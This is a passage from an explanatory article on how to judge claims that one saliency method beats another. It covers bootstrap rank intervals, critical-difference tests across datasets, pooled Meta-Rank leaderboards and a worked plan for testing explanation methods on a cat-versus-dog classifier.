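$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the next step, which is how much noise lowers the correlation between two sets of results:

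$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

For example, if the halves of Dogs vs. Cats correlate at 0.6 and the halves of ImageNet at 0.9, the full-sample reliabilities are 0.75 and 0.95. The observed rankings would then correlate at only about 0.84 even if the true rankings were identical. An observed correlation of 0.8 would therefore mean nearly perfect agreement, while 0.4 would point to a real difference. Both formulas are only approximate for rank correlations, especially with as few as five methods.

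The Focus study didn't include this control, but we can estimate its result. If the published averages for AlexNet on Dogs vs. Cats are the true ones and we split the 200 mosaics into two halves of 100, LRP and Grad-CAM would swap places between the halves about 28% of the time, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad about 49% of the time. The five methods other than LIME would be in the same order in both halves only about 36% of the time. The Spearman correlation of 0.9 between ImageNet and Dogs vs. Cats on AlexNet is therefore about what we would expect between two halves of Dogs vs. Cats.

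*Benchmark Transparency* (2024) turns the same idea into a significance test. It draws 200 random test sets, ranks the models on each, and measures how far each ranking is from the average one. A ranking from a special kind of test data counts as different only if its distance from the average falls outside the middle 95% of those distances.

A high split-half correlation shows only that there were enough images, since both halves use the same network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Testing more images on ResNet-50 therefore can't establish that a ranking holds for transformers.

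### Resampling the ranks

The bootstrap shows how uncertain each method's place is. It imitates the drawing of new test sets by resampling the images the evaluator already has:

1. Draw $n$ images at random from the $n$ test images, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every method's score for each drawn image, which preserves the pairing.
3. Average the scores and rank the methods.
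4. Repeat several thousand times and record each method's place every time.

A method's confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of its places across the resamples. A method might come second in the original ranking and have an interval from first to fifth. The same resamples can also give a confidence band for a deletion curve, which covers the middle 95% of the average probabilities at each removal step. To compare two methods, the evaluator should draw the band around the difference between their curves. Separate bands don't account for both methods being tested on the same images, so they can overlap even when one method is clearly better.

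When comparing two datasets, the evaluator resamples each one separately. If the images stay the same and only the removal value or the score changes, the evaluator should use the same resampled images for both conditions. *RankShift* (2026) follows this rule in comparing software that reads documents. *Benchmark^2* (2026) summarizes the result as the average Kendall's tau between pairs of resampled rankings and calls anything above 0.7 high, though that cut-off is for language-model benchmarks.

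The ordinary bootstrap understates the uncertainty in a ranking when methods are close, as *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) showed. Even if two methods are equally good, one will be slightly ahead in any real sample. If that lead is one standard error, the same method will also lead in about 84% of the resamples, although its true chance of leading on new images is 50%. Drawing fewer than $n$ images for each resample reduces the problem. In an example that ranked schools, resamples 35.5% of the full size made the intervals for the schools' ranks 58% longer on average, and the widest interval covered 81% of the possible ranks.

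Bootstrap rankings and significance tests can disagree. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018) found cases where the winner was highly significantly better than the runner-up but the bootstrap ranking varied widely, and cases where the reverse was true. This can happen when the test and the ranking measure different things. If method A beats method B by 0.01 on 90% of images and loses by 0.09 on the rest, their averages are equal, so each would rank first in about half of the bootstrap samples. A Wilcoxon test on a few hundred images would still strongly favour A, because it uses the rank of each difference instead of its size.

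Few studies vary the number of images to see when a ranking stops changing. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) ran a similar test, but it ranks explanation methods by the responses of AI models standing in for human participants, not by deletion or insertion. It drew 10,000 resamples at each sample size. On average, 93.4% of pairs of conditions kept the same order as in the full data with 100 responses, and 96.7% did with 300. At the same rates, a ranking of 14 saliency methods would have about six of its 91 pairs in the wrong order with 100 images and about three with 300. The true error could be larger, because the resamples came from the same data as the ranking they were checked against.

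## What would justify saying that one method beats another?

A researcher who writes that method A beats method B could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A is better on these images with this network | both methods' scores on the same images, with the same measure and settings |
| A is better on this dataset with this network | a random sample of the dataset's images and a lead well above its standard error |
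| A is better in general | leads on enough separate datasets and networks |

The claim about these images needs only arithmetic, plus a few repeat runs for methods with random steps, such as RISE. Adding images from the same dataset extends that claim to more pictures and shrinks the standard error, which makes the claim about the dataset more certain. It doesn't strengthen the general claim. If A leads B by 0.02 on ImageNet, testing a million more ImageNet photographs would give a very precise estimate of that lead, but B could still lead on Dogs vs. Cats. All three claims compare scores, so they apply to faithfulness only as far as the score measures it.

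### How many datasets does a general claim need?

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, worked out how to test whether one learning algorithm beats another. The sample size in these tests is the number of datasets, regardless of how many images each contains, so a paper that uses 50,000 photographs from ImageNet alone has a sample size of one.

Demšar advises against averaging scores across datasets, because scores from different problems may not be comparable and one extreme result can outweigh all the others. Deletion scores have this problem. A gap that looks large with a thousand classes can shrink to almost nothing with two, so ImageNet would dominate the average. Ranks avoid this. The researcher ranks the methods on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks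 are at least this far apart:

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

This is the critical difference. Here $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ is the number of datasets, and $q$ is a constant that grows with the number of methods. For eight methods and a 5% chance of a false alarm, $q$ is 3.031, which gives these values:

| Datasets | Critical difference for 8 methods |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 5.2 |
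| 10 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 1.5 |

With eight methods, the largest possible gap in average rank is 7, between a method that always comes first and one that always comes last. This test therefore can't establish any difference with two datasets. With four datasets, it could separate a method that always came first from one that averaged seventh place, but not from one that averaged sixth. Separating two methods that are one place apart on average would take about 110 datasets.

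The formula is a rough approximation for so few datasets, but simple counting leads to a similar conclusion. Two equally good methods would finish in the same order across two datasets half the time, and across four datasets one time in eight.

A researcher who names two methods in advance needs fewer datasets. Demšar recommends comparing them with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the datasets by the size of the gap between the methods, then adds up the ranks of the datasets each method won. In Demšar's example, two versions of a decision-tree program ran on 14 datasets. The rank sums were 93 and 12, and the difference was significant because the smaller sum was below the cutoff of 21. Even a method that wins on every dataset needs at least six datasets to reach the 5% level. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera,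 2008) describes more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs of methods.

These tests assume that each dataset gives a reliable score and that the datasets are independent. A ranking from 150 images may not be reliable enough. Independence is harder to achieve, because researchers reuse images and networks. The benchmark by Duan and colleagues has 26 test cases but only four datasets. Setting $N$ to 26 instead of 4 would lower the critical difference from 5.2 to 2.1, but it would treat three networks trained on the same food photographs as three separate pieces of evidence. It is safer to average each method's rank over the networks first, so that each dataset counts once.

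Ranks don't reflect the size of a lead, so a method could have the best average rank even if it wins only narrowly on most datasets and fails badly on a few.

### What recent papers test and report

Recent papers that propose a method rarely use enough datasets to support a general claim. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl and colleagues introduce AHA, a network that learns to produce saliency maps for another network. They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, and scored each method by its insertion score minus its deletion score. On ViT-B/16, AHA scored 0.527 with three steps of fine-tuning on each image, compared with 0.496 for TIS, the best of eight existing methods.

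The results tables give no margins of error, but with this many images sampling error hardly matters. If the differences between the two methods had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.0009. AHA's lead of 0.031 therefore supports a claim about ImageNet and this network. But the lead depends on fine-tuning. Without it, AHA scored 0.473 and TIS won, although AHA was about 70 times faster, so a user who needs speed might still prefer it.

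AHA also has an advantage on this measure because it trains on approximations of the deletion and insertion scores, and its fine-tuning improves the same quantities on the test image. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are only proxies for explanation quality, and report that AHA also did well on other measures. They limit the result to ImageNet and vision transformers in their conclusion, but in the abstract they mention "consistent quantitative improvements" without naming a dataset.

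Jeanneret and colleagues propose HiT, a vision transformer that adds up separate contributions from each patch of the image, so it produces its own saliency maps. They compared these maps with maps from Grad-CAM and attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers, on the same HiT networks. The six datasets were ImageNet and sets of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and pets. In the version of insertion that starts from an image filled with zeros, HiT's maps scored 0.57 on ImageNet against 0.49 for Grad-CAM, and 0.67 against 0.64 on the pets. The main text gives neither margins of error nor the number of test images.

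Six datasets are much better than one, but barely enough. With three methods, the critical difference in average rank is 1.35, so even if HiT's maps came first and Grad-CAM's second on all six datasets, the gap of 1 would not be significant. A Wilcoxon test on that pair alone would just reach significance, but only if the datasets were independent. They aren't fully independent, because the dog photographs come from ImageNet and the networks for the five smaller datasets were pretrained on ImageNet.

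Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that HiT's maps are more faithful than the alternatives. The comparison supports this for HiT networks, where all three kinds of map explain the same classifier. It doesn't help someone choose a method for an existing ResNet, because only HiT networks produce HiT's maps. Switching to HiT would also reduce accuracy. The larger HiT reached 75.0% on ImageNet, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B, an ordinary vision transformer.

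Other recent papers vary in the same way. Møller and colleagues ranked methods on ImageNet, while Alkhatib and Lowry used six datasets. Testing on ImageNet alone goes back to at least 2017. Duan and colleagues' list of earlier studies gives one image dataset, ImageNet, and one network for that year's paper introducing Integrated Gradients.

Better reporting would at least let readers see which claim a paper can support. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that uses saliency scores:

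1. the model, and whether the method explains a logit, a probability or something else
2. what counts as a feature, such as a pixel or a patch, and any processing of the map before display
3. the baseline image
4. what replaces a missing feature
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. which mathematical guarantees the method has
7. approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty
8. the result of a sanity check, such as randomising the network's weights
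9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known ways in which the method can fail in this setting

The checklist's one-paragraph example for Integrated Gradients specifies a ResNet-50, the logit of the predicted class, a heavily blurred baseline and 200 steps along the path, so a reader could reproduce the maps. It reports an insertion score of 0.74 but not how many images were used to compute it, and none of the ten checklist items requires the number of images or datasets. A paper could therefore complete the checklist and still claim that one method is better in general after testing on a single dataset.

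Sarpong and Commey designed the list for reporting attributions, not for ranking methods, and they call it a proposal rather than an agreed standard. To justify saying that one method beats another, a paper would also need to report the number of images and how the researchers chose them, the average difference between the methods with its standard error, and separate results for each dataset and network.

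### Pooling many rankings

Instead of testing whether one method wins everywhere, Duan and colleagues pool their 26 rankings, which often disagree, into one score called Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods, they find the share of test cases in which A ranks above B and convert it to log-odds:

$$L_{AB} = \ln\frac{P_{AB}}{1-P_{AB}}$$

If A ranks above B in 20 of the 26 cases, $P_{AB}$ is 0.77 and the log-odds are 1.20. If each wins 13 cases, the log-odds are 0. Each method then gets a score $\kappa$ such that

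$$\kappa_A - \kappa_B = L_{AB}$$

for every pair. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so there are 28 equations for eight scores, and usually no set of scores satisfies them all exactly. The scores have to be a compromise. The formula also needs some adjustment when one method wins every case, because the log-odds are then infinite.

The next table shows the leaderboard. The last column converts the gap between neighbouring scores back into a probability.

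| Place | Method | Meta-Rank score | Implied chance of beating the next method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input×Gradient | 2.32 | 56% |
| 2 | Integrated Gradients | 2.07 | 73% |
| 3 | DeepLIFT | 1.08 | 76% |
| 4 | Plain gradient | −0.05 | 54% |
| 5 | LRP | −0.22 | 51% |
| 6 | Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 | 67% |
| 7 | Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 95% |
| 8 | Deconvolution | −3.97 | – |

Deconvolution is clearly the worst of the eight methods in these tests, but which method is best is much less certain. Input×Gradient's 56% chance of beating Integrated Gradients corresponds to winning about 15 of the 26 cases, a result that two equally good methods would often produce by luck.

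Pooling makes sense for a developer who can't run any tests, since it reduces the influence of any one odd dataset or network. It is also quick to update, because combining the rankings of 64 methods takes about an eighth of a second once the test results are available.

But the pooled order depends on which cases are in the pool. Ten of the 26 cases use aerial photographs, six use ImageNet, six use food and four use scenes. Aerial photographs have the most weight only because Duan and colleagues trained five networks on them. The pool has no two-class dataset and no vision transformer, so the pooled winner could perform poorly for a developer who uses either.

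Pooling also can't remove a bias that all the cases share. Duan and colleagues expect a wider range of cases to dilute the distortion from removing pixels. That would work if the distortion favoured different methods in different cases. But if the removal value favoured the same method throughout, as black favours Input×Gradient over the plain gradient on a linear model, adding cases would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

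### Testing on the task at hand

Gevaert and colleagues recommend a new benchmark for every use. The user first picks a simple baseline to beat, such as a random map, and chooses measures, using a small pilot study if necessary. The user then discards any method that fails the weight-randomisation test, scores the rest on a larger set of images, and compares the best few in pairs.

When Gevaert and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, four methods reached the final comparisons. DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP didn't differ significantly on most measures, and neither won on all the rest, so Grad-CAM advanced because it needed less computing time. In the last comparison, DeepSHAP did better on some measures and Grad-CAM on others. The researchers suggest showing both maps, or only Grad-CAM's if computing time matters.

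The procedure narrowed a long list of methods to two but did not find a winner. That result is useful to a developer but will disappoint anyone who wants a ranking. Gevaert and colleagues call their guidelines exploratory and say it is still hard to prove that one method is strictly better when the measures contradict each other.

A new benchmark solves the problem of a mismatched dataset, but it still has every weakness of the measures it uses. The pilot study keeps measures that rank the methods similarly from image to image, but this consistency doesn't show that a measure is right. For example, a measure that gave higher scores to marks near the centre of the picture would rank a fixed central blob first on every photograph. That measure would easily pass the pilot, although the blob contains no information about the network.

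Kowsar and colleagues' *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* includes a guide that recommends methods by network and type of image. For medical images, it suggests Grad-CAM for most uses of ViT-Base and Occlusion for most uses of CLIP. The study's results give some support to choosing by network. SmoothGrad ranks first overall with ResNet-50 but near the bottom with ViT-Base, and the top-ranked method differs between ViT-Base and CLIP even though both use the same transformer design.

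The individual recommendations are supported by less evidence. Ultrasound and skin images have one dataset each, so recommending plain gradient for ultrasound on ResNet-50 relies on at most 156 pictures. For ordinary photographs on ResNet-50, the guide suggests SmoothGrad for faithfulness, although the paper's table ranks Grad-CAM first on ImageNet. For skin images, it suggests Guided Backpropagation with both ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, even though that method fails the weight-randomisation test. The average ranks the guide is based on also contain the errors described earlier. Kowsar and colleagues tell users to check the recommendations on their own network and type of image, so the guide is at best useful for drawing up a shortlist.

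### A two-class classifier and a win on ImageNet

Suppose a developer has a ResNet-50 that separates cats from dogs. A paper reports that, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a different ResNet-50, a new method beats Grad-CAM on deletion by 0.03 on average. If the per-image differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the lead is about ten standard errors. The developer can accept that the new method has the better deletion score on ImageNet with that network, and that it is worth trying. The result doesn't establish which method is better on cats and dogs. The shared network design helps only a little, because the two networks have different weights and are trained for different tasks.

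The developer can find out with a small experiment:

1. Choose three candidates, such as the new method, Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient. Add a random map and an edge filter as controls.
2. Randomise the classifier's weights and drop any candidate whose maps hardly change.
3. Fill a whole image with each possible removal value. Keep two values for which the classifier gives both animals a probability near 0.5.
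4. Have the methods explain the logit of the predicted animal minus the logit of the other, and use the same difference for the deletion and insertion scores. This avoids the flattening of two-class probabilities near 1.
5. Run a pilot on about 60 photographs to see how much the difference between two methods varies from image to image.
6. Score the methods on new photographs, half cats and half dogs, and compare them image by image.

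The pilot determines how many photographs the last step needs. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 logit and the developer cares about leads of at least 0.2 logits, comparing three methods takes about 260 photographs. With 20 removal steps, two removal values, two scores and five kinds of map, that requires about 104,000 runs of the classifier, plus the computation needed to make the maps.

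Suppose the new method leads Grad-CAM on deletion by 0.30 logits, with a standard error of 0.06. The lead holds for both animals and both removal values, but the new method trails on insertion by 0.25. The developer can say that the new method is better at finding pixels whose removal lowers this classifier's score, but would be wrong to say that it beats Grad-CAM without naming the measure. If the new method had led with only one of the two removal values, the developer would also have to name that value when making the deletion claim.

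A planted clue can help decide between the two methods. Sarpong and Commey describe such a test for text classifiers, in which researchers add a known shortcut to the training data, confirm the model uses it, and check whether the saliency method finds it. Here, the developer could add a small green dot to most of the cat photographs and retrain a copy of the classifier on them. If adding the dot to a dog photograph changes the answer to "cat", the copy relies on the dot, and a faithful map of that photograph should mark it.

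This test also favours some methods. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may blur a small dot, while a broad clue such as a carpet would suit it better. The planted clue should therefore resemble the shortcuts the developer is worried about. The copy is also a different network from the original. Even so, if the new method finds the dot in 90% of photographs and Grad-CAM in 60%, the developer has good reason to use the new method to look for small shortcuts in this classifier. For a classifier that sorts X-rays, the developer would have to run the experiment again.
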